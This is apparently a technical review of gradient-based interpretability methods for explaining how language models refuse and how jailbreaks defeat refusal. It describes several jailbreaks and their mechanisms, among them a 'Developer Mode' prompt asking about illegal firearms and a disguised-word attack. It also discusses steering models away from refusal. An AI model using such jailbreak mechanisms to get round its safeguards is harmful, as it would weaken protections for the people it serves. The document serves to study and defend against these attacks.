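LOCA doesn't need very accurate scores, however. In a one-off ranking, errors accumulate because each choice assumes that the earlier patches worked as predicted. LOCA applies each patch before computing the next gradient, so a bad prediction wastes a patch but doesn't distort later choices. The gradient only guides which patch to try next, and success is measured by whether the patched model begins to refuse. The extra computation is modest, as LOCA takes about 7 seconds to choose 20 patches, compared with 2 seconds for methods that rank once.

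The check covers only the first token. When a jailbreak makes the model begin with the same word as its refusal, LOCA counts the case as a success from the start. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the type of jailbreak largely predicts such failures.

A classifier also judged full replies for 50 jailbreaks of Llama. LOCA left fewer harmful replies than the other two methods at every layer. But this test was run after all 20 patches, so it doesn't show that the first six or eight are enough to change the whole reply. The classifier looks for harmful content, so it might count a reply as harmless because the patches made it incoherent. The other methods partially control for this, since they made the same number of patches.

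### What an explanation looks like

In a case study, Kumar and Ahuja examined a jailbreak that told Llama to act as if it were in a privileged "Developer Mode" and then asked about acquiring illegal firearms. At layer 11, two patches restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful chat requests, and the other weakened a feature that is active when users ask for code. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and also made the request look like a harmless programming question.

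The same jailbreak took five patches at layer 3. The last column is e^(−KL), an estimate of the probability of refusing. This estimate assumes the model was nearly certain of its first token when it refused the original request.

| Feature is most active on | Change | KL divergence afterwards | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 | 2% |
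| Newsletters, cookies and logins | −0.39 | 2.71 | 7% |
| Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 | 37% |
| The same feature, at another token | −1.20 | 0.77 | 46% |
| Harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 | 67% |

The last patch made the model refuse by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they have probably misinterpreted that feature. The patch also seems more important than it was because it happened to take the probability past 50%, but the third patch reduced the divergence far more.

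LOCA's patching method may partly explain these odd labels. The labels describe texts on which an SAE unit is active, but LOCA changes the activation's projection onto the unit's direction, and that projection can be non-zero even when the unit is inactive. The directions also overlap, since the SAE has more than 125,000 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A patch along the "chemical companies" direction therefore changes the projections onto many others, and one of those changes might produce the patch's effect.

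When applied to early layers, LOCA mostly selects tokens from the user's request, while in middle layers it relies more on punctuation and the template tokens at the end of the prompt. The gradient is more accurate in later layers, but by then the model may have already classified the request as harmful. Copying a "harmful request" feature from the end of the refused prompt would restore that classification without showing how the jailbreak had prevented it. Early layers could reveal more about how the jailbreak does this, but the gradient is less reliable there and the features are harder to interpret.

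## Do refusal circuits found with gradients hold up under intervention?

The best-tested refusal circuit found with gradients holds up fairly well under intervention, but it describes how a steering vector makes a model refuse or comply, not how a model decides on its own. For ordinary refusals and jailbreaks, researchers have tested much less of what they found with gradients. Some of the tests were also easier to pass than they look.

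A circuit needs more testing than a short list of features does. LOCA's patches only have to restore one refusal, but a circuit is also a claim about the thousands of connections it leaves out.

### A circuit for steering

Cheng and colleagues used EAP-IG, which averages gradients along a path between two runs, to find which connections a steering vector acts through. They scored every edge from the steered layer onwards in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The two runs have the same text and differ only in whether the researchers add the vector at every token, so the method doesn't need a twin prompt. But the circuit can't include anything before the steered layer, where the model may already have detected that a request is harmful.

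The circuit covers whole replies, not just their first token. Cheng and colleagues gave the model the reply that it had written under steering, and at each position they computed

m = logit of the steered model's next token − logit of the unsteered model's next token

They skipped positions where both versions chose the same token and averaged each edge's scores over the remaining positions. They then repeated this with replies written without steering.

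Averaging over many positions in each reply avoids relying on one opening word, but it changes what the circuit explains. In Gemma, 80 steered replies to harmful prompts supplied 10,280 positions, or about 128 per reply. The first few words of an ordinary chat model's reply usually determine whether it refuses or answers, so the average mostly reflects how the model continues after that.

Cheng and colleagues recovered 85% of the vector's effect on m in Gemma by steering only about 10% of the model's edges and keeping the others at their unsteered values. The same recovery took 11% of the edges in Llama and 8% in Qwen. When they steered only the edges outside the circuit, they recovered almost nothing. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

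These two controls are weaker than they look, because a circuit can affect the logits only through edges into the output layer, and both controls include few of those edges. The part of Gemma that Cheng and colleagues studied has 100 such edges, and their counts imply that the circuit includes about 92 of them. The complement has the other 8, so it could hardly have changed the output whatever else it contained. The circuits for Llama and Qwen include about 81% and 94% of the output edges. A random circuit with a fifth of Gemma's edges would include only about 20 of the 100.

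A fairer random circuit would have the same number of edges of each type as the real one. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a similar control. It uses EAP-IG to choose which weights to edit so that a model refuses more selectively, and compares the result with edits to the same kind of MLP weights made without a circuit. This separates the benefit of finding a circuit from the benefit of editing only MLPs.

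Cheng and colleagues also found that circuits transfer between steering vectors. They computed refusal vectors in three ways, one by averaging activations and two by training. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), yet a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. The vectors aren't fully independent, because the training data for the second and third included replies produced by steering with the first. Testing a vector for a behavior unrelated to refusal would show whether the circuit is specific to refusal or carries any strong signal added at that layer.

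The clearest support for the gradient scores comes from a test on generated text. Cheng and colleagues used the scores to decide which entries of a steering vector to keep, then steered Gemma towards refusal with those entries. Gemma answered 99% of harmless prompts without steering, but only 6.5% when steered with the 5% of entries chosen by gradient score. It answered 48% when the same number of entries were chosen by size, and 87.5% when they were chosen at random. The gradient scores therefore identified the important parts of the vector much better than size did.

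### Does steering change where the model attends?

Few of the highest-scoring edges lead to the queries and keys that determine where attention heads attend. These are the shares of edges that do, where "highest-scoring" means roughly the top tenth of the circuit:

| Model | All edges | Edges in the circuit | Highest-scoring edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.1% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6% | 43.8% | 7.5% |
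| Qwen 3 8B | 81.2% | 43.5% | 5.8% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through the values, which hold the information that heads copy, rather than through attention patterns. But saturated attention would produce the same scores, because an edge into the query or key of a saturated head gets a near-zero score even if full steering would shift the head's attention.

EAP-IG reduces this risk by taking gradients at ten strengths between no steering and full steering, but it can still miss a head that switches abruptly between two of those strengths. The circuit's faithfulness doesn't resolve the question either, because over two fifths of the circuit's edges in Llama and Qwen lead to queries and keys.

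Ruling out saturation therefore takes a test that doesn't use gradients. For every new token, Cheng and colleagues ran each model without steering, stored its attention weights, and then ran it with steering while forcing every head to use the stored weights. Steering could still change what the heads copied, but not where they attended. If the gradients had missed important shifts in attention, steering would have stopped working.

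It mostly kept working. The table compares this test with three others that blocked different effects of steering:

| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.8 points |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 points |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 points |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 points |

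The 8.83% that Cheng and colleagues report is an average of six changes in percentage points. They steered each of the three models towards refusal on harmless prompts and away from it on harmful ones. The losses ranged from 3 to 15 points. Llama's were 11 and 15, so attention patterns matter somewhat in that model. The stored weights may also include some effects of steering, because the unsteered run processes words that the steered model generated. Even so, saturation is unlikely to explain most of the low scores, given the large gap between 8.8 and 64 points.

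There is also a simple reason to expect this result. The researchers added the same vector at every token. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of token positions, this adds one vector κ to every key and one vector ν to every value. For a given query q, every attention score then rises by the same amount, q · κ, which cancels in the softmax:

e^(s_t + q·κ) / Σ e^(s_j + q·κ) = e^(s_t) / Σ e^(s_j)

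The change to the values doesn't cancel. The weights add up to 1, so the head picks up exactly ν wherever it attends:

Σ w_t (v_t + ν) = Σ w_t v_t + ν

Steering can still redirect attention by changing the query or by acting through the layers in between, but it doesn't have to.

The test with frozen attention shows that steering hardly needs to change where heads attend, but it doesn't show that a model could refuse the phone request wherever its heads attended. In that request, some head has to attend to the name of the private individual. Researchers could test how much ordinary refusals depend on where heads attend by running a refused request with the attention weights from its harmless twin.

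### Screening heads in nine trained models

Nguyen and colleagues studied refusals without steering. They applied their three training methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which gave nine models. In each model, they patched layer activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones to find the five layers with the largest effects. They then used gradients to shortlist five attention heads in those layers, and tested those heads and the five layers' MLPs with exact patching.

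The component effects they report are therefore exact, unlike the edge scores of Cheng and colleagues, but they didn't test whether the selected components together reproduce refusal, or whether the model can refuse without them.

The table shows the main effects as shares of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A positive number means the component supports refusal, and a negative number means it works against refusal.

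| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning-augmented | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | MLP 31: +0.90 | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | All components: +0.24 to +0.47 | MLP 39: −0.44; MLP 37: +0.25 | All components: +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs support refusal | MLP 31: −0.36 | MLP 32: +0.48; head 11 in layer 31: +0.19 |

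Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method changes how a model computes refusals, and that in Llama both reasoning data and preference optimisation shift this computation from attention heads to MLPs. But their comparison favours MLPs, because they treated each MLP layer as one large component and measured each of the 16 or 32 attention heads in a layer separately. They also measured every MLP in the selected layers exactly, but only five of the heads.

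They describe the uniform effects in Gemma as redundant encoding. But if the components were interchangeable, patching one should change little, as with the OR gate. Here each patch alone covers a quarter to a half of the distance to the harmless prompt, and the effects of at least ten components add up to more than twice the full distance. This looks more like an AND gate, in which refusal depends on every component. Components that push in the opposite direction could also explain the total.

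To check how stable the rankings were, Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times. Rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.79 to 0.90 in Qwen and 0.63 to 0.81 in Llama. In Gemma it averaged 0.93 after reasoning-augmented training, but only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after preference optimisation. These low correlations are unsurprising because the components' effects are so similar that small fluctuations reorder them. The top component stayed in the top five in at least 79% of resamples for every model.

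Resampling the prompts shows how much the rankings depend on the choice of prompts, but not how much they depend on the shortlist, because a head that the gradient screened out is missing from every resample. It also doesn't capture variation between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

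### What the screening could have missed

Nguyen and colleagues warn that attribution patching can get the sign of an effect wrong, so that a component that seems to support refusal actually works against it. They attribute this to the gradient capturing direct effects but not indirect ones, but a gradient includes every path through later layers. A wrong sign is more likely to come from a bad estimate of the effects along those paths. In the earlier example of cancellation, overstating the indirect effect by half instead of a quarter would give an estimated total of −1 when the true total is +1.

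Their appendices plot gradient scores beside exact effects for the MLPs, and they note changes of sign after reasoning-augmented training. They make no such comparison for heads, the only components they screened by gradient. The MLP results don't fill this gap, because gradient estimates are usually least accurate for components such as whole MLP layers. Gradient scores for the shortlisted heads could be more accurate than the MLP plots suggest, but that wouldn't show whether the scores for the other heads are accurate.

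Checking this would not have taken much compute for models of this size. Five layers contain 160 heads each in Llama and Qwen, and 80 in Gemma. Patching all 160 on 256 prompt pairs takes about 41,000 forward passes.

The choice of layers probably matters more. By the last few layers, the residual stream at the end of the prompt contains nearly everything that determines the first token, so copying it is bound to have a large effect. In Gemma after supervised fine-tuning, the five top-ranked layers were the last five. Nguyen and colleagues left out earlier layers because they expected these to encode concepts of harm from pre-training rather than carry out the refusal. Their circuits therefore describe the end of the computation, not how the model recognised the request as harmful.

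Their steering results fit this interpretation. They steered the reasoning-trained Gemma towards refusal at two sets of layers and measured how many adversarial prompts still succeeded. Steering at mostly earlier layers, where the refusal direction was relatively large, cut the success rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers with the largest patching effects cut it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Part of this difference may arise because a change in an earlier layer can affect more later layers.

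Steering individual heads didn't confirm their importance either. In Llama, steering broke the model's output. In one example this happened even at a strength of zero, so the software itself must have disturbed the model. In Gemma, steering one head made little difference, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to self-repair.

Selecting weights that other abilities depend on can be as serious a problem as missing weights that affect refusal. Arora and colleagues compared ways of finding the weights responsible for refusal. The weights chosen by their trained scores affected refusal while mostly preserving other abilities, but those chosen by expected gradients (a variant of integrated gradients that samples the path at random) also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

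### What an attribution graph holds fixed

The circuits discussed so far summarise many prompts. An attribution graph instead shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for a refusal and one for a jailbreak.

A transcoder, a network that imitates MLPs using sparse features, replaced the model's MLPs. Error terms corrected whatever the transcoder got wrong on a given prompt, and the attention patterns and normalisation factors stayed at their values from the original run. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier features. One feature's effect on another's input is therefore exactly linear, so saturated attention can't distort it.

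But the graph avoids the saturation only by leaving out any effect that a feature has by changing where heads attend. The test by Cheng and colleagues suggests that this omission would matter little for steered refusals, but there is no such evidence for ordinary refusals.

The jailbreak prompt disguised a dangerous word, and the graph indicated that the model didn't put the word together internally before writing it. The model then finished its sentence before refusing. If the graph is accurate, the attack worked by delaying the model's recognition of harm rather than by suppressing a refusal already under way.

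Lindsey and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing or strengthening groups of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the reply changed as the graphs predicted. This is an informative test because the original model may behave differently from the replacement model used to build the graphs. The evidence is selective, though, because the researchers tested connections they had picked out as important, and they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

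*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) cites their work as an example of high-strength interventions, which, like strong steering, may not show what a feature does at its natural values.

### Features that switch on after an intervention

Li also identifies an error that affects attribution graphs built from TopK SAEs, in which only the k features with the highest scores stay active. The usual graph is built on the assumption that an intervention changes how active these features are but not which features are active.

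Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An intervention on an earlier layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The graph predicts that the second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 2.8 and that the third stays at zero. In fact the second drops to zero and the third jumps to 2.9. As with saturation, the gradient for the third feature is zero even though the intervention changes its activation, but here the cause is a score below a cut-off rather than above a cap.

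Across five pairs of public SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In the pair Li studied most closely, the median error of the predicted activations was 0.739, where 1 is the error from predicting no change at all. Adding the predicted changes to the scores and then selecting the top k again reduced this error to 0.121. For an SAE that keeps every positive score, the usual graph's error was only 0.075, because that SAE's features increase gradually from zero instead of jumping.

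However, the improved graph was worse at predicting what the model would do. On a test of subject–verb agreement, its average error in the predicted logit difference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. In the example, swapping one feature for another looks like a large change, but the model's own activation may hardly have changed. The SAE's reconstruction error normally shifts to cancel the difference, but the prediction holds that error fixed.

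A refusal graph could therefore correctly predict which features an intervention activates but not whether the model refuses, or the reverse. Li didn't test refusal, and the largest model had only 160 million parameters. But the features most at risk are those that become active only when others change, such as the dormant "hydra" features reported for refusal.

Gradient methods can also be slower than running the interventions, which weakens the usual reason for accepting such errors. In the study, computing the exact effects of 48 interventions at one position took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while the improved graph took 10.3. Gradients save time when they replace a very large number of experiments, but not always when they replace a few dozen.

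### Four jailbreaks and no restored refusals

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, drew graphs for 30 attempted jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B-chat. They weighted each edge by a gradient times an activation, and compared each attack with a benign prompt. Four attacks succeeded. For each of these, the researchers set to zero the three features whose activation had risen most over the benign prompt. The model still didn't refuse in any of the four.

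Wagle and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, which compensate for one another when some are missing. This is possible, but they mention only a preliminary analysis of this compensation and don't show the results. Several aspects of the experiment could also explain the failure without compensation.

The researchers chose the three features by how strongly they were active, not by their gradient scores or their effects on the output, and they acknowledge that a highly active feature may hardly matter. The failure is therefore not evidence against the gradients. The three features also made up only about 15% of the additional activation.

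The benign prompts are a bigger problem. One pair compares a question about cooking with an attack that moves from cooking to explosives. The features that appear only in the attack will include many that represent explosives, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to refuse when they are removed. The comparison also can't reveal a refusal feature that the attack suppressed, because such a feature would normally be inactive on the benign prompt too. Wagle and colleagues found no suppressed features in 23 of the 30 pairs. To find suppressed refusal features, they would need to compare the attack with a plainly worded version of the harmful request that the model refuses, as LOCA does. They would then need to restore the missing features rather than remove the new ones.

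The graphs cover at most the first ten layers, so they leave out most of the model. Even in those layers, the transcoder features may capture little of the computation. With error terms included, the output had an average KL divergence of 0.0014 from the original model's, but a close match is almost guaranteed because error terms add back whatever the features miss. Without them, the divergence was 47, so the graphs can reproduce a jailbreak without explaining how it works.

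Four cases are also too few to rule out an effect. If the intervention restored refusals half the time, it would still fail four times in a row in one experiment out of 16. The outcomes are somewhat uncertain too, because the replies were only ten tokens long. One attack counted as successful produced a reply that began "As a responsible and ethical AI language", which could easily be the start of a refusal. The researchers say longer replies went on to give technical content.

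Their main positive finding is a correlation of 0.46 between an attack's success and "path rerouting", a measure of how much the strongest paths in the benign graph changed under attack. They didn't intervene on any path, so they can't say whether rerouting caused the successes or only accompanied them. They also ran the analysis on another 500 pairs, in which 42 attacks succeeded. The benign and harmful prompts in these pairs were on unrelated topics, so their graphs had almost no features in common, and the measure was zero for every pair.

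Wagle and colleagues tested one model, and every intervention failed. In the paper's abstract, however, they describe experiments on multiple models and write that "targeted interventions on identified vulnerability motifs improve model robustness".

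## How can a misleading attribution be caught?

The surest way to check a gradient estimate is to run the experiment it replaces. For whole attention heads this takes less time than you might expect, and for smaller components some methods can help choose which experiments to run. But even exact scores for every head can miss two heads that each compensate when the other is removed, so attributions for refusal also need checks unrelated to gradient accuracy.

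### What exact patching would cost

In a model with 1,024 attention heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, patching each head separately on 256 pairs of refused and answered prompts takes 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 forward passes, plus the runs that supply the activations. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, equivalent to about 1,024 forward passes in total.

Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads in Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds on a data-centre GPU. At that rate, all 262,144 measurements would take about 38 minutes. Their prompts were short factual sentences, so requests in a chat template would take longer, probably hours rather than days. A researcher who only wants scores for whole heads in a model of this size can usually measure them exactly instead of estimating them with gradients.

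Gradients become worthwhile for smaller units. Scoring each head separately at 100 token positions would take more than two and a half days at the same rate, and there are far more SAE features than heads. The checks below are mainly for those cases, but the example uses 1,024 heads to keep the arithmetic simple.

### Flagging suspicious estimates

Zhang and Wang divide the error of a gradient estimate into a curvature term and a remainder. Their reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate itself:

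R = ½ |δᵀHδ| / |∇m · δ|

Curvature would hardly change the estimate when R is small, but could double or cancel it when R is near 1. For head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small, which attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th, the estimate was 0.174 and the curvature term was 0.230. R was therefore 1.32, a clear sign that the estimate could be misleading.

Zhang and Wang tested whether the score could detect estimates that were wrong by more than 50%, using 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a cut-off of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). If the same rates held for 1,024 heads, the score would flag about 410, of which roughly 150 would have bad estimates, and it would miss another 18 bad estimates.

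These rates may not hold in other tests. In a separate test on the same model, the same cut-off flagged only 7% of components. The score also worked much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which suggests that many of its mistakes involve components with little effect.

### Correcting them

The curvature term can also correct the estimate. Zhang and Wang simply add it:

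corrected estimate = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Differentiating the scalar ∇m · δ gives Hδ in one extra backward pass, without computing the whole Hessian H, which would be enormous.

If the patch is large, curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide to curvature further along. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

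sum over K steps of [∇m · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀH(δ/K)]

For a smooth function, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K² or faster. These are the errors for the five heads with the largest true effects:

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, completing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, comparing years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
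| Pythia-410M, completing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, but using five steps fixed this. For factual recall in Llama, neither the single correction nor the five steps helped much.

A single correction can also leave a large error. When the 6-point signal is removed in the three-signal example, one correction raises the predicted drop in the probability of refusal from 0.040 to only 0.158, while the true drop is 0.724. Two corrections give 0.724, but that is partly luck, because three give 0.773. The score R is about 3 here, which correctly indicates that the estimate is bad, even though one correction can't fix it.

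Zhang and Wang combine these tools in a workflow they call Screen–Flag–Fix, which scores every component with attribution patching, flags those with a high R, and corrects only the flagged ones. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, this achieved 97% of the possible improvement with a reported 28% of the computation. The saving is doubtful because R contains the curvature term, so computing R for every component already gives every one-step correction.

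The workflow makes more sense if the fix is exact patching. Zhang and Wang count the correction as two backward passes per head and prompt, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass. In later work with a third author, they compared several methods on the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The errors below are the summed errors as a share of the summed true effects on the name task:

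| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Exact patching of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching every neuron in the layer.

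Zhang and Wang also describe computing the corrections for all heads together, in two backward passes per prompt. This takes far less computation, but the combined product mixes each head's own curvature with its interactions with other heads. Suppose m = xy and both inputs go from 1 to 0. Removing x alone lowers m by 1, as the gradient predicts, but the combined product adds 0.5 to the estimate for x, changing it from the correct −1 to −0.5. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined interactions were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included.

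### When the curvature is zero too

R works on the sigmoid because slope and curvature fade together, so their ratio stays informative. It can fail completely at a hard cap. Return to the two harm detectors, and let s be their sum, which is 2 on the harmful prompt. Suppose the refusal measure also depends slightly on s through another path:

m = 10 · min(1, s) + 0.2s − 5

If we now patch an earlier component that feeds both detectors, so that s falls from 2 to 0, the true effect is −10.4. The slope at s = 2 is only 0.2, so the gradient estimate is −0.4. The curvature at s = 2 is zero, so R is also zero, which is the best possible reliability score even though the estimate is off by 10.

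Without the extra path, the gradient estimate would be exactly zero. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite in that case, so the component is still flagged, but a one-step correction would add nothing. The five-step version gives a better estimate, −8.4 in the example above, because two of its five points lie below the cap.

Checks on accuracy can't reveal that a single detector matters, because its small gradient estimate is correct.

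### Looking outside the shortlist

A shortlist leaves out any head that the gradient missed. The simplest remedy is to patch a random sample of the other heads as well.

Zhang and colleagues also use such a sample to correct the estimates they don't check. In each layer of Gemma-2-9B, they measured 64 neurons, spread evenly over large and small estimates, and added the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They used another 192 measurements to check the largest estimates. This left 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings, so the components that researchers normally verify are a poor guide to the rest.

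A second version learns each head's typical error from earlier prompts. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79% on factual recall, but raised that error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. This version learned only from heads with large estimates and left at least 72% of heads uncorrected, so it can't correct a false zero.

Kramár and colleagues offer a way to limit how large a missed effect could be. They developed it for AtP*, their improved version of attribution patching, but it works with any ranking:

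1. Set aside the highest-scoring components.
2. Put each remaining component into a random subset with probability q, patch the whole subset on a random prompt pair, and record the effect. Repeat many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.
4. Use the standard error of that difference to calculate the largest effect that the data don't rule out. The highest such value over all components is the bound.

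Suppose q is 0.1 and the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit. After 10,000 runs, each difference has a standard error of about 0.03. Even if no remaining head mattered, the largest of about 1,000 differences would probably be near 0.11 by chance. The 95% bound would then be about 0.16 logits, which is reassuring if the decision margin is 5 logits.

The bound assumes that effects roughly add up. If components interact in pairs, each estimate is off by q times the component's total interaction with the others. This bias can be useful for refusal. Removing both harm detectors lowers m by 10, but removing either one alone does nothing, so with q = 0.1 each detector gets an estimate of −1 instead of zero. But interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The bound also applies to an average over prompts, so a head that matters for only one kind of harmful request could go unnoticed.

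### Would other prompts give the same answer?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats an attribution as an estimate from a sample of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. For gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging scores over many pairs reduces noise. With 256 pairs, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of about 6% of the mean. But when a cut-off decides which connections belong to a circuit, even a small change in score can move a borderline connection in or out.

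Méloux and colleagues resampled their datasets 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and ran circuit discovery on each resample, mostly with EAP-IG. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average was 0.56, meaning that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With new prompts from the same source, the average was 0.79. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples for calling a circuit stable.

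The choice of settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and what it patched in reduced the overlap between two circuits to 0.086. But one circuit had 10 connections and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. Many of the circuits also explained the model poorly. On the name task, they had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Larger circuits that reproduce the behaviour may be more stable.

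A stable attribution can still be wrong, since a false zero can recur in every resample. Disagreement between methods also doesn't prove that one of them is wrong. Eswar and colleagues tested two selections of weights, and both increased refusals even though they hardly overlapped (but still about ten times as much as chance would produce).

### Checks for refusal

Computing gradients on both the refused and the answered prompt takes one extra backward pass per pair. A head that scores high on the answered prompt and near zero on the refused one might have a backup, or its effect might be saturated. If exact patching of the head in the refusing run has a large effect, the gradient was wrong; if it has almost none, the head may have a backup. The two gradient scores should stay separate because their average is the same for the OR and AND gates. Researchers have patched refusals in both directions,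 but the value of comparing gradients from both prompts is an inference from the worked examples.

Suspected backups call for joint removal. For two heads, the interaction is

effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

This is −10 for the OR gate, +10 for the AND gate and 0 when the detectors' effects are additive. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, too many to test on every prompt, but 20 suspicious heads form only 190 pairs.

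Studies of refusal have removed larger sets. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searches for sets of SAE features whose joint removal makes a model comply, and Siu and colleagues tested both their selected components and the ones left over. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) describes a particularly complete test. The researchers steered a model away from refusal and controlled which connections could carry the effect. Their circuit had 8,000 of 194,117 connections, and they counted refusals in freely written replies to 64 new prompts:

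| Connections that carried the steering | Refusals out of 64 |
|---|---|
| None | 63 |
| All | 2 |
| Only the circuit | 6 |
| Only a matched random set | 63 |
| All except the circuit | 63 |
| All except the random set | 5 |

The circuit accounted for most of the effect, and the effect disappeared without it. Like the circuits of Cheng and colleagues, it explains how steering works, but the paper does not present it as the only circuit for natural refusal.

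Sorting prompts by decision margin would show whether gradients fail on firm refusals. Researchers could divide the 256 pairs into four groups by the logit difference on the refused prompt, then compare estimated and exact effects in each group. If the estimates become too small as the margin grows, even when effects are measured by a logit difference, saturation inside the network is a likely cause. This check remains untested on refusal. Gradient size, which Arditi suggested for finding borderline prompts, would be a bad way to choose prompts for this test because it favours prompts with steep slopes.

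Researchers already use the last check, scoring full replies for refusal and coherence. The test in the table above counted refusals in full replies for every condition.

### The procedure for 1,024 heads

This is one possible budget for the example, counting a backward pass as two forward passes:

| Step | Forward passes | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients from both sides | 1,536 | Worked examples |
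| Exact patching of the top 50 heads | 12,800 | Used on refusal, with shorter lists |
| Exact patching of 50 random heads | 12,800 | Other tasks |
| 10,000 random subsets | 10,000 | Other tasks |
| All pairs of 20 suspicious heads | 48,640 | Larger sets tested on refusal |
| Resampling prompts and sorting by margin | None beyond the above | Resampling used on refusal; sorting untested |
| Full replies under the main interventions | Depends on length | Used on refusal |

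The reliability score and the curvature correction are not in this budget because they take more compute per head than exact patching, and Zhang and Wang did not test them on refusal.

The steps that need a fixed number of forward passes take 85,776 in total, about a third as many as patching every head. More than half of those passes test pairs of heads, which patching heads one at a time would not cover. For whole heads, it is therefore simpler to patch all of them in both directions and use any remaining time for joint removals.
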